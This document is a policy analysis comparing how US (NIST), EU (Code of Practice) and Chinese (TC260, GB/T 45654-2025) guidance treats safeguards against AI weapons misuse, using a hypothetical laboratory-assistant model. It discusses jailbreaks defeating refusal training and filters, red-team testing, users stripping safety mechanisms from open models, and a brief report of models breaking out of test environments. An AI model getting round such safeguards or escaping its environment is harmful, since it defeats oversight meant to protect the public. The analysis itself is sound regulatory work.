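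This makes the security rules easier to inspect. Two inspectors with access to the company's systems would agree on the length of an encryption key and on whether a registry exists. They might disagree about measures qualified by "as appropriate", such as confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. The commitment stops applying once the company publishes the model's weights, and it never applies to a model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

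Misuse safeguards could follow the same pattern. A hypothetical entry might read: "prevention of anonymous access to laboratory troubleshooting, through (a) verification of each user's institution". A company could then use a different method if it showed that the method also kept anonymous users from getting this help. The drafters probably did not apply the pattern to misuse because security engineers have long experience with controls such as encryption, while the recitals call finding the most effective methods for AI safety an "evolving challenge".

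### What signatories report about their safeguards

Signatories choose their own safeguards, so the AI Office depends heavily on what they report. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out the key performance indicators its drafters had considered, sharpens the reporting commitments instead and tells stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final version.

The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory prepares before placing a model on the market. Its contents on safeguards include:

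- a description of every safety mitigation in place, how it satisfies Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are
- a comparison of the risk with the mitigations in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
- the topics on which the company intends the model to refuse, and the system prompt
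- a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid
- any available reports from independent outside evaluators

Under the chapter's appendix on evaluations, the more a company relies on a safeguard to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks and hostile retraining. It must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Testers trying to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities must match the skill of the attackers in question. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the company has searched and found nobody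 qualified.

NIST gives similar advice on red-teaming, but signatories to the Code have committed to doing it. An inspector can easily check whether a report contains the five samples and a section on limitations. Judging the results is harder because the chapter sets no pass mark. If testers get past a biology filter in three attempts out of a thousand, one inspector may call the filter sufficiently robust, while another may object that an attacker can make a thousand attempts.

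The AI Office may also receive the description of the safeguards late. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the due date, provided it sends an interim one at once. In the interim report, the company has to explain why it went ahead and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can leave the detailed account of safeguards for the full report. The model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office receives that account.

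The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except for any required by national security laws that bind the company. An American developer might therefore have to remove the weapons-related test results that an EU inspector most needs. The public gets at most a summary, which omits commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A foreign inspector without an arrangement with the company or the Office would see only that summary.

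### Guidance issued in 2026

The text of Measure 5.1 appears not to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission's website still offered the original chapter in August 2026, and in October GovAI still described a revised Code as a future possibility. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs recommended regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years, and continued guidance from the AI Office on how to comply. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Staffing affects how well the Office can inspect, because judging whether a safeguard is "appropriate" takes more expertise than checking for a registry.

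The AI Office has given guidance on other parts of the chapter. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade press article, describes a meeting on 17 July 2026 of the Signatory Taskforce, which brings the signatories together under the Office. The Office explained that providers can use data on how people actually use a model when they assess its risks.

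The Office also addressed *marginal-risk clauses*, which allow a company to release a riskier model because competitors already sell comparably unsafe ones. It accepts them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure, but it has not settled on a method for judging the evidence. NIST's draft is more favourable to such arguments because it recommends counting rival models among the tools an attacker already has. A company could therefore cite the same rival model to support a low estimate of marginal risk in the United States, but find that the Office gave the comparison little weight.

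The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist for assigning four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The AI Office does not appear to have issued a comparable checklist for Measure 5.1. Inspectors therefore have much less official guidance for judging a company's safeguards, such as filters, than for judging how it assigns responsibility.

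### GovAI's case for named responses

On 19 October 2026 GovAI published recommendations on how providers and the AI Office should handle biological risk under the Act. GovAI made them partly because providers have wide discretion and their evaluations are hard to compare.

GovAI also found that evaluations have mostly covered the public version of a model, with less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users capabilities that others do not get. The Code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard, but people in such a programme may be using a more dangerous model than the one in the report, so that version needs its own assessment. GovAI adds that the Office can see little of how companies monitor and respond to new findings on biological risk, before or after release.

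In an open letter, the Future Society and other organisations raise a similar concern, warning that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has started to ask companies for more information, including details of safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. It says providers should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, set up processes for monitoring and reporting incidents after release, and report how well their safeguards withstand biological misuse. They should also report uplift in a standard format, which would let an inspector compare two companies' results. The fifth priority, to "map capability thresholds to named responses", bears most directly on how to write a safeguard requirement. GovAI has some stake in the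 outcome, since SecureBio (2026) lists it as a member of a consortium that won an AI Office contract to monitor CBRN risks. SecureBio is to develop biological evaluations under that contract.

Capability thresholds, which GovAI researchers had also recommended to NIST, work much like the Code's risk tiers. Mapping a threshold to a named response means stating in advance which safeguards a company will have in place when a model reaches it. The Code partly does this, since signatories already describe, at a high level, the mitigations each tier would need. A company that wrote "strong access controls" could instead write "verification of each user's identity and institution", which would make that check a requirement, at least for that company, when a model reached the tier. If the AI Office matched safeguards to tiers itself, the same named safeguards would apply to every signatory.

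The main advantage is that an inspector could check the promise. Once a model had reached the threshold, the inspector would only have to check whether the named safeguard was running. Naming the safeguard in advance also lets a company make the decision before a launch date is pressing. The industry is used to thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds.

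Much of the difficulty is deciding when a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that all current biological thresholds depend on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, so developers still have to use their judgement. Two inspectors could agree that a company had promised identity checks at a threshold but disagree about whether its model had reached it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that biology may have no clear threshold. A model may instead help a little more with each step of an attack as it improves.

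Companies already act before a threshold is clearly crossed. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic judged that the model met its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it introduced protective measures for both. An inspector who checked only for the measures required at a crossed threshold would have missed some of these. The post proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles an attacker faces.

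More levels would suit a gradual risk better, and NIST's three classes of biological capability show that an agency can write them. But more levels would also give companies and inspectors more boundaries to argue over. This seems less of a problem where a threshold is a score on a fixed test, because two inspectors can rerun the test and know whether the named response is required, though the score may be a poor measure of real danger.

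A named response can also go out of date, or a company can install a weak version of it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, prefers not to prescribe measures and proposes a public taxonomy that would show what each provider means by "safe", which evaluations it treats as conclusive and when it stops testing, without requiring any particular answer. This would help the AI Office compare companies, but an inspector could not use it to decide which of two different choices complies.

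The EU could also follow its own rules on theft by naming a default response for each threshold and letting providers substitute another that achieves the same objective. Companies could then adopt better safeguards without waiting for a revision of the Code, but they would have to prove that their substitutes were equivalent. For a biology filter, that would mean showing that the substitute stops at least as much misuse, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure that.

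## What the Chinese framework and standards name

China has numerical pass marks for some AI safeguards, including how often a model must refuse. These pass marks apply to illegal and harmful content in services for the public. Chinese advice on AI misuse for weapons is in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no comparable test for whether a developer has followed it.

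### Weapons in the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists risks and then technical measures against them. It warns that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same entry covers cyber weapons that find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically. Unlike NIST and the EU Code, it does not mention radiological weapons.

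TC260's most definite measure is that developers should strictly select training data to exclude sensitive data in high-risk fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. TC260 offers no alternative and attaches no condition, so a developer that kept such data would not have followed the text. The other two documents are less firm. NIST writes only that leaving out certain biological data may help, and the EU Code includes data filtering as one example on a list.

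TC260 does not define "sensitive", so two inspectors might disagree about whether a nuclear physics textbook qualifies. It also does not specify how much sensitive data may get past a filter or how a company should show that its filter works. According to China Daily, the second edition acknowledges that broad training datasets may contain foundational knowledge related to these weapons. A company that took the instruction literally might therefore have to remove much ordinary science.

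TC260 also asks providers to limit what a service does according to how people use it, and to remove functions that users might abuse. A bank's customer service assistant, for example, has no reason to explain how to grow bacteria, and an inspector could easily check whether it does. Such limits matter much less for a general assistant, since almost any question is within its scope.

The third measure is to improve tracing of the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. TC260 does not explain how to do this. A company would probably need to know who its users are and keep records of their requests, but the measure does not mention identity checks. TC260 proposes digital certificates elsewhere in the framework, but these would label AI systems that serve the public, not the people using them.

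TC260's framework also suggests registering AI systems that reach a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and requiring them to have safety protection from design to maintenance. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it gives no figure for the threshold.

### How the editions differ

TC260 has updated the framework every September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, compares the first edition to a declaration and the 2025 edition, Framework 2.0, to an instruction manual. Framework 2.0 has more than 30 measures arranged by stage, from research to everyday use, including the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version and logging activity once a system is running. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese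 standards, notes that the second edition kept the overall structure and added detail to each section.

The instruction on weapons data did not become more detailed in the 2025 edition, and the words that Sheehan and Singer quote from it are almost identical to those of 2024. TC260 did explain the danger more fully, warning of losing control over knowledge of these weapons and of terrorists acquiring that knowledge through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system looks up documents while it answers. Excluding data from training does little about this, because the system gets the documents from a database or the web after training. A provider would need to control which documents the system can retrieve, or filter its answers.

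Framework 2.0 also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find the countermeasure unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. Data filtering gives partial protection because it still works after a model's weights are released, and Chinese developers often release theirs.

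The third edition of TC260's framework came out on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 updated the classification of risks and adjusted the measures against them. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the threat to cybersecurity its own category, with three risks: attackers can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, defences built on fixed rules fall behind, and AI agents may start their own attacks while pursuing a legitimate task. It also mentions recent cases in which models broke out of a test environment and entered real systems.

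TC260 also observes in the 2026 edition that the company behind a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so the rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. An inspector can therefore examine an open model directly but cannot assume that people still use the version that passed inspection.

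TC260 wants to grade risks and match the response to the grade. The South Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the 2026 edition has five grades and that individual industries are to develop them into detailed rules. If regulators attached particular safeguards to particular grades, they would be requiring those safeguards whenever a risk received that grade.

The grading may not suit weapons very well, though. It depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent the system is. A specialised biology model with a few hundred users could get a low grade for scale even if it gave dangerous help.

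### The standard for public services

The second layer of Chinese guidance is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its full text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), applies to organisations that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it.

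The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process they use to file with the authorities. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Tech Jacks Solutions, lists it as recommended rather than mandatory. But a company that has to file has a practical reason to follow it.

The checks start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider must not collect from that source. After collection it samples the data again and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the training data using keywords, classifiers, human spot checks or other methods.

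An appendix describes the tools a provider should build. The keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, and the provider updates it at least weekly. There are also three banks of test questions, updated at least monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions for testing whether the model's answers contain any of the listed risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse

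The third bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. It stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive, because a model that declined every question about Chinese history would fail this bank even if it did well on the second.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
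|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
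| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A provider can therefore pass the fourth test even if its model answers 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse.

The 90 per cent mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so a company could not pass by adding a good output filter to a poorly trained model. The test helps an inspector tell refusal training from output control, which look much alike to a user.

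The rules on running the service require providers to detect harmful user input with keywords, classifiers or other means. Providers must also announce a rule for suspending users who keep entering such material, though each provider decides how many attempts to allow. Staff must monitor the service, in numbers that suit its size. If a model runs on the user's device, a security module must check its output.

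Assessors can check most of these requirements. For each item, the appendix lists what to examine and what result to expect, and in most cases one missing result means the provider does not comply. Two inspectors who put the same questions to the same model should get similar scores, but they might not if each company brought its own question bank, because an easier bank gives a better score. People also have to judge many of the answers, so under the standard, providers should write down how they identify each risk.

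The figures differ in standing. The 5 per cent limit for data sources and the 90 per cent mark for answers are in the main text. The main text also requires models to refuse certain questions, but the 95 per cent figure for refusals is only in the appendix, which is "for reference". The marks for filtered data and the size of the keyword list are also only in the appendix. A provider that used a different refusal test could argue that it still met the requirement.

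### The thirty-one risks

These tests cover only the 31 dangers on the standard's list. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of other people, including privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

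None of the entries mentions weapons, dangerous pathogens or cyberattacks. An inspector could count a recipe for nerve gas as a failure under one of the broader entries, such as endangering national security, endangering someone's health or "other content prohibited by laws". The entry on terrorism fits less well because it concerns promotion, and dangerous laboratory instructions may not promote anything. Two inspectors might therefore disagree about whether the recipe counts as a failure.

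The minimums for each risk also give companies little reason to include weapons. The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 entries. A company could use some of the other 7,500 for the names of toxins and explosives, but it could also use all of them for politics and pornography.

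The rule on refusals could work against caution. Providers must have the model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. A question about why a bacterial culture keeps dying is not obviously extreme. NIST would class help with it as high-impact and suggests checking the user's institution first, but the Chinese rule, read literally, requires the model to answer anyone who asks. This probably has little effect in practice, because the standard does not require the set of questions that the model should not refuse to include any on biology. But a provider that refused such requests could not cite the standard as justification.

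The tests also do not involve a skilled attacker. Assessors ask the model questions from a question bank and score the answers. They check a provider's defences against malicious input by reading its documents and monitoring logs. A red team of the kind NIST describes would spend days rewording a request until the model complied.

### Real-name registration

China requires identity checks for users, usually known as real-name registration, in other rules, but GB/T 45654-2025 does not include one. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to collect users' real identities before providing services such as phone lines, internet access and messaging. Rules from 2023 on synthetic media extend this to services that generate content, whose providers can verify users by mobile number or identity card number before letting them publish. Because phone numbers are also registered,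 an account opened with one can be traced to a named person.

Real-name registration is a know-your-customer check in the basic sense that it identifies the user. It does not involve asking where the person works or why they want the model's help, so a toxicologist and someone planning a poisoning, both with valid phone numbers, would get accounts with access to the same functions.

Vetting for dangerous capabilities happens before a user gets access, and the user can be refused. Real-name registration could serve as the basic identity check in NIST's lowest access tier but would not meet the requirements of the stricter tiers.

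Registration is more useful after misuse has happened. If a provider keeps its logs, the police can find out who asked for help with a weapon, and knowing this may deter some people. Registration would also serve TC260's aim of tracing end use. It doesn't affect people who download a model's weights and run it themselves.

An inspector can check a company's user registration by trying to open an account. To check whether the company vets users properly, the inspector would need its files on applicants and would have to judge which of them deserved access.

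### Labels in the two layers

In the table, the framework's labels apply to weapons, and the standard's labels apply to the 31 risks it lists. The framework column follows the 2024 text. TC260 repeated that text's instruction on data filtering in 2025.

| Safeguard | Framework, for weapons | GB/T 45654-2025, for listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Left open | Named as an example |
| Data filtering | Required | Required |
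| Staged access | Left open | Left open |
| Know-your-customer check | Left open | Left open |
| Output control | Left open | Required |

The standard requires that a model refuse what it should, but providers can choose how to make the model safer. Refusal training is therefore only an example, and fine-tuning on safety data is one of the suggested methods. A provider would have difficulty meeting the requirement without some form of refusal training, so in practice providers are under more pressure to use it than the label "example" implies.

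It is less clear whether the framework names staged access. Limiting a service according to how people use it comes close to reserving risky functions for certain users, but a provider could also remove a function for everyone. The standard broadly requires providers to demonstrate that generative AI is safe in each field where they offer it, and staged access could help them do so. It also requires them to keep minors out of unsuitable services, which an identity check could help with.

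For weapons, every label in the standard's column becomes "left open" at best. A provider could rely on the entry on content prohibited by law to filter out weapons data and block requests about pathogens, but it would have to decide for itself that the entry applied.

### Political content and weapons

One reading of these texts is that China prescribes most where it worries about political content and least where it worries about weapons. Sheehan and Singer support the first half, describing control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. CSET translated a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes in its introduction that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people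 from physical harm.

The keyword minimums in GB/T 45654-2025 support the same conclusion, since they are highest for socialist values and the only others are for discrimination. The framework makes a similar distinction. To prevent discrimination, TC260 recommends both filtering the training data and verifying the outputs. It also wants providers to identify and control untruthful outputs. Against weapons it names only the data filter, the service limits and the tracing of end use.

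The standard covers more than political content, however. Its list also includes pornography, privacy, copyright and bad medical information, which regulators elsewhere worry about too. China prescribes most for harmful content in general, and gives political content the most weight.

China's weapons guidance tells developers to exclude sensitive data, which is the most direct demand for a named safeguard on weapons in any of the three main documents. However, the guidance has no legal force and no test for whether developers have complied.

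The difference may also partly reflect how hard the tests are to write. An assessor can usually tell from the answer alone whether it insults an ethnic group, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes a specialist, who must also consider what the user could have found elsewhere. A public bank of such questions, with model answers for assessors, might help attackers. The US and EU face the same problems, and neither NIST nor the EU has published pass marks for tests of weapons misuse either.

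The standard's omission of weapons does not show that Chinese regulators are indifferent to them, because the standard is meant for services that could influence the public. A separate standard could deal with weapons, but there does not appear to be one yet.

The work on binding rules that began in 2026 is about agents. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a newsletter from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a Chinese research centre for industrial control security, reports that the authorities approved a plan in July for a mandatory national standard on the safety of agent applications, and that the government intends to speed up work on an AI Law. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes a May 2026 policy that requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. These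 rules could reduce the danger of cyberattacks by agents acting without instruction, but they would do much less about a person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen.

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises that go further. Industry bodies and research institutes published a set of safety commitments in July 2025, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. They added the prevention of risks from frontier AI to a version from December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing.

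China could extend its content tests to weapons fairly easily. The standards body would have to add a 32nd risk to its list, with its own keywords and test questions, and inspectors could then check for it as they do for the other 31. But the pass marks would have to be much stricter, since a model that answered 15 of 300 questions about nerve agents could do far more damage than one that gave 15 offensive answers. The rule that a model must answer every question that is not obviously extreme would also have to change, because many of the questions most useful to a weapon maker look like ordinary laboratory work.

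## One model taken through all three sets of guidance

The table has four columns for three jurisdictions because China covers weapons and ordinary content in separate documents. Each cell gives a safeguard's status and the clause it is based on. The framework column follows the 2024 text, and the last column covers the standard's 31 content risks, not weapons.

| Safeguard | US: AI 800-1 | EU: Code of Practice | China: framework, for weapons | China: GB/T 45654-2025, for listed risks |
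|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Named as an example (Appendix B, D.3.1, E.3.1) | Named as an example (Measure 5.1, item 3) | Left open (limits on a service's functions) | Named as an example (rule that models refuse certain questions) |
| Data filtering | Named as an example (Appendix B, D.3.1) | Named as an example (Measure 5.1, item 1) | Required (exclusion of sensitive training data) | Required (filtering of all training data) |
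| Staged access | Named as an example (Appendix B, D.3.1, E.3.1) | Named as an example (Measure 5.1, item 4) | Left open (limits on a service's functions) | Left open (duty to show safety in each field of use) |
| Know-your-customer check | Named as an example (D.3.1, E.3.1); left open for nuclear and radiological weapons | Left open ("vetted users" in Measure 5.1, item 4) | Left open (tracing of end use) | Left open (protection of minors) |
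| Output control | Named as an example (Appendix B, D.3.1, E.3.1) | Named as an example (Measure 5.1, item 2) | Left open (limits on a service's functions) | Required (detection of harmful user input) |

### A laboratory assistant in three markets

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose model to the public in the United States, the EU and China, through a chat site and an API. The company keeps the weights on its own servers. When users describe a failed experiment or upload a photograph of it, the model usually finds the mistake. The company has trained the model to refuse requests about weapons and filters its outputs. It did not remove hazardous material from the training data, and it does not check who its users are. It is large enough for both the EU rules and California's SB 53 to apply, and it has signed the EU Code.

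#### The United States

No federal rule requires the company to do anything about these safeguards. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the framework doesn't have to include data filtering or identity checks.

If the company also chooses to follow the NIST draft, its main difficulty is open access. NIST puts laboratory troubleshooting in its high-impact class, for which it suggests proof of affiliation and closer monitoring. The company's filter provides some of the monitoring, but anyone with an email address can use the model. Under the draft, the company would keep the records suggested for Practices 5.1 to 5.3 and explain why a filter with open access protects the public as well as vetting would. It would have less need to defend the missing data filter, since NIST warns that filtering can impede legitimate researchers.

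NIST also describes a less demanding way to argue that the risk is manageable. If laboratory studies have shown that an existing model gives real help with making viruses, and the new model scores much lower on troubleshooting questions, the developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. A company whose model scores higher could not use this argument.

#### The European Union

In the EU, the company has much more to do before launch. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The company then uses its own CBRN risk tiers to decide whether it can launch.

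Suppose testers find that the model helps novices rescue a failed culture when its safeguards are off, but helps them much less when the safeguards are on. The company has to put this comparison in its Model Report, along with the conditions under which its case for launching would no longer hold. An obvious condition is that someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats both the refusal training and the filter. If that happened, the company would have to update the report within a reasonable time.

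After launch, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This would let them distinguish what the model can do from what the filter blocks. The company must also keep a detailed description of its safeguards for at least ten years.

A signatory can skip this access if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the conditions are stricter than those for NIST's comparison. The company must know the reference model in detail, as it does its own earlier models, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. So a company could cite a rival's closed model in its American records but could hardly use it as a reference model in the EU.

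The company may omit the data filter and the identity check. To justify leaving out the data filter, it could cite a recital in which signatories recognise the value of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and argue that an output filter does this better than removing biology from the training data. Leaving out the identity check would be harder to defend if competitors admitted only vetted users to similar functions.

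Even a complete report would not prove that the company complies with the AI Act, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a European policy brief, puts the maximum fine for breaching the Act at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

#### China

The company would fail in China even without a review of biological risks, because it filtered none of its training data for the listed risks and breaks the real-name rules.

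The company could add identity checks fairly quickly, but data filtering is the hardest of the five safeguards to add later because the model has already learned from the data. To comply in China, the company would probably have to train a new model. Unlearning, which NIST suggests, would not meet the wording of the Chinese rules because they concern what goes into the training data. In the United States or the EU, the company might only have to explain the omission in a few paragraphs.

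A new model trained on data filtered only for the listed risks could pass the standard and still have learned from that data how to grow pathogens. The company would then be going against TC260's instruction to exclude sensitive weapons data. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, AGORA's database entry on the 2024 text, classes the framework as applying mainly to the private sector. The instruction is therefore meant for companies like this one, though they don't have to follow it.

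To meet the standard, the company would have to keep its keyword list, its question banks, its test results and its rule for suspending users. It could leave out staged access and any check on where users work. It would have little to justify except its own refusal test, if it used one.

The Chinese risk grades would not add a safeguard either. SESEC lists five grades in the 2025 edition, from low to extremely serious. A capable model open to the whole public would probably be graded above low, but TC260 has not tied any of the five safeguards to a grade. That could change. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after publishing that edition, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

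### Replacing the output filter with identity checks

Now suppose the company removes the output filter and requires every user to show an identity document. Everything else stays the same.

| Question | Output filter, no identity check | Identity check, no output filter |
|---|---|---|
| US: does the company follow the advice on laboratory troubleshooting? | Partly: it monitors but does not vet users | Partly: it identifies users but does not check their institution or monitor them |
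| EU: are the safeguards "appropriate"? | Arguable; the weak point is open access | Arguable; the weak point is jailbreaks |
| China: does it detect harmful user input? | Yes | No |
| China: does it register users' real identities? | No | Yes |
| China: does it filter training data? | No | No |

In the United States, the company breaks no federal rule in either case, but it has to change its explanation. NIST's tiers add safeguards as the danger rises, so an identity check does not make up for missing monitoring. The company could ask users to prove their affiliation with a university or employer, which would meet another part of the advice. But only refusal training would stop the model from answering questions about how to spread an agent, so a verified user with a working jailbreak would get an answer. NIST considers blocking particularly important for those questions.

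EU inspectors might disagree with each other about the new arrangement. Under Measure 5.1, signatories take their release strategy into account, so limiting who can use the model counts in the company's favour. One inspector might accept that few attackers would submit a passport to use the model. Another might object that refusal training alone is not "sufficiently robust", since verified users can jailbreak a model as easily as anonymous ones.

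The timing of the paperwork is clearer. Samwald and colleagues treat versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so removing the filter probably counts as a deliberate change to the model. The company's case for launching relied on that filter, so the company would have to complete a new risk assessment and update its Model Report before the change reached users. Under NIST's Practice 5.2, developers need only consider repeating red-team tests, and only when they add safeguards.

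In China, the company now meets the real-name rules but no longer meets the requirement to detect harmful input, unless it keeps a separate detector. Its score on the main test of answers should stay the same, because that test does not take output filters into account.

Two inspectors would probably agree on all three verdicts under the Chinese guidance, but none of those verdicts concerns the risk that makes this model worrying. The disagreement in the EU is about that risk.

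### Where the texts agree and differ

Data filtering is the only safeguard that all four texts name. NIST and the EU Code present it as one option among several, while China requires it in both layers. The two Chinese requirements cover different material, and only the one on listed risks includes numbers.

For weapons, data filtering is the only one of the five safeguards that the American, EU and Chinese guidance all name. Three of the four texts name refusal training and output control, but the Chinese text among those three is the content standard, not the guidance on weapons.

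The know-your-customer check has the least support in the table. Only NIST names it, and only for chemical, biological and cyber risks. Staged access has slightly more support because the EU Code also names it. The table's labels understate identity checks in China, where real-name registration applies. But registering users is not the same as vetting them, so none of the three requires the kind of check that NIST suggests for high-impact capabilities.

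No cell in the table is labelled "required under a stated condition". Such a rule might require a company to verify users' institutions once tests showed that its model helped novices grow viruses. NIST only suggests its tiers, TC260 excludes weapons data regardless of what the model can do, and each signatory to the EU Code writes its own conditions. In the hypothetical case, an inspector could therefore establish that the model is good at laboratory troubleshooting and still have no common rule for which safeguard that requires.

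### Published comparisons

Soder and Prović compare the EU Code with American and British guidance, the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI and the promises that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They find broad agreement on risk management, model evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny, and conclude that the differences lie "not in the what, but in the how". The American and EU columns above fit this conclusion, since they differ on only one safeguard.

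They also call the Code more prescriptive than the other texts. This is true of its deadlines, its reports and the risks it lists, but NIST gives more detailed advice on safeguards against misuse. Their view probably differs because the American text in their comparison is NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework, not AI 800-1. They do note that the Code requires state-of-the-art safety measures without specifying which ones.

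Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with the same general NIST framework, because both are non-regulatory guidance that could shape later standards or rules. The two are similar in legal force, but TC260 is firmer on weapons data.

METR (2025) wrote a template safety framework for developers, marking which clauses come from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A company could adapt it for both regimes, but the template relies on METR's own reading of the Code. Signatories have to include a "high-level description" of their risk processes, which METR interprets as covering how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6. A company that read the phrase more loosely could write a much shorter document.

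Soder and Prović want governments to develop shared technical standards and recognise each other's assessments. For the invented model, this looks feasible between the United States and the EU. Both the NIST draft and the Code call for records of the testers' expertise, time and access, so one well-run red-team exercise could supply evidence for both. Chinese test results could not replace that exercise, because the Chinese question banks are not required to cover weapons. The red-team records would not help a Chinese assessor either, who needs samples of filtered training data.

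## What theory says about checking a measure and checking an outcome

Legal scholars studied the trade-off between precise and open-ended requirements in fields such as food safety and pollution long before it came up in AI. Much of their work concerns who has to gather the information needed to decide what a law requires, and when.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a command a *rule* if the lawmaker settles its content before anyone acts, and a *standard* if a court or inspector fills in much of the content afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. (A technical standard such as China's GB/T 45654-2025 consists mostly of rules in this sense.)

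*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance which conduct is best. Standards cost more to use, because people have to work out what they mean before acting and a judge has to do so again afterwards. Rules also have the advantage that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

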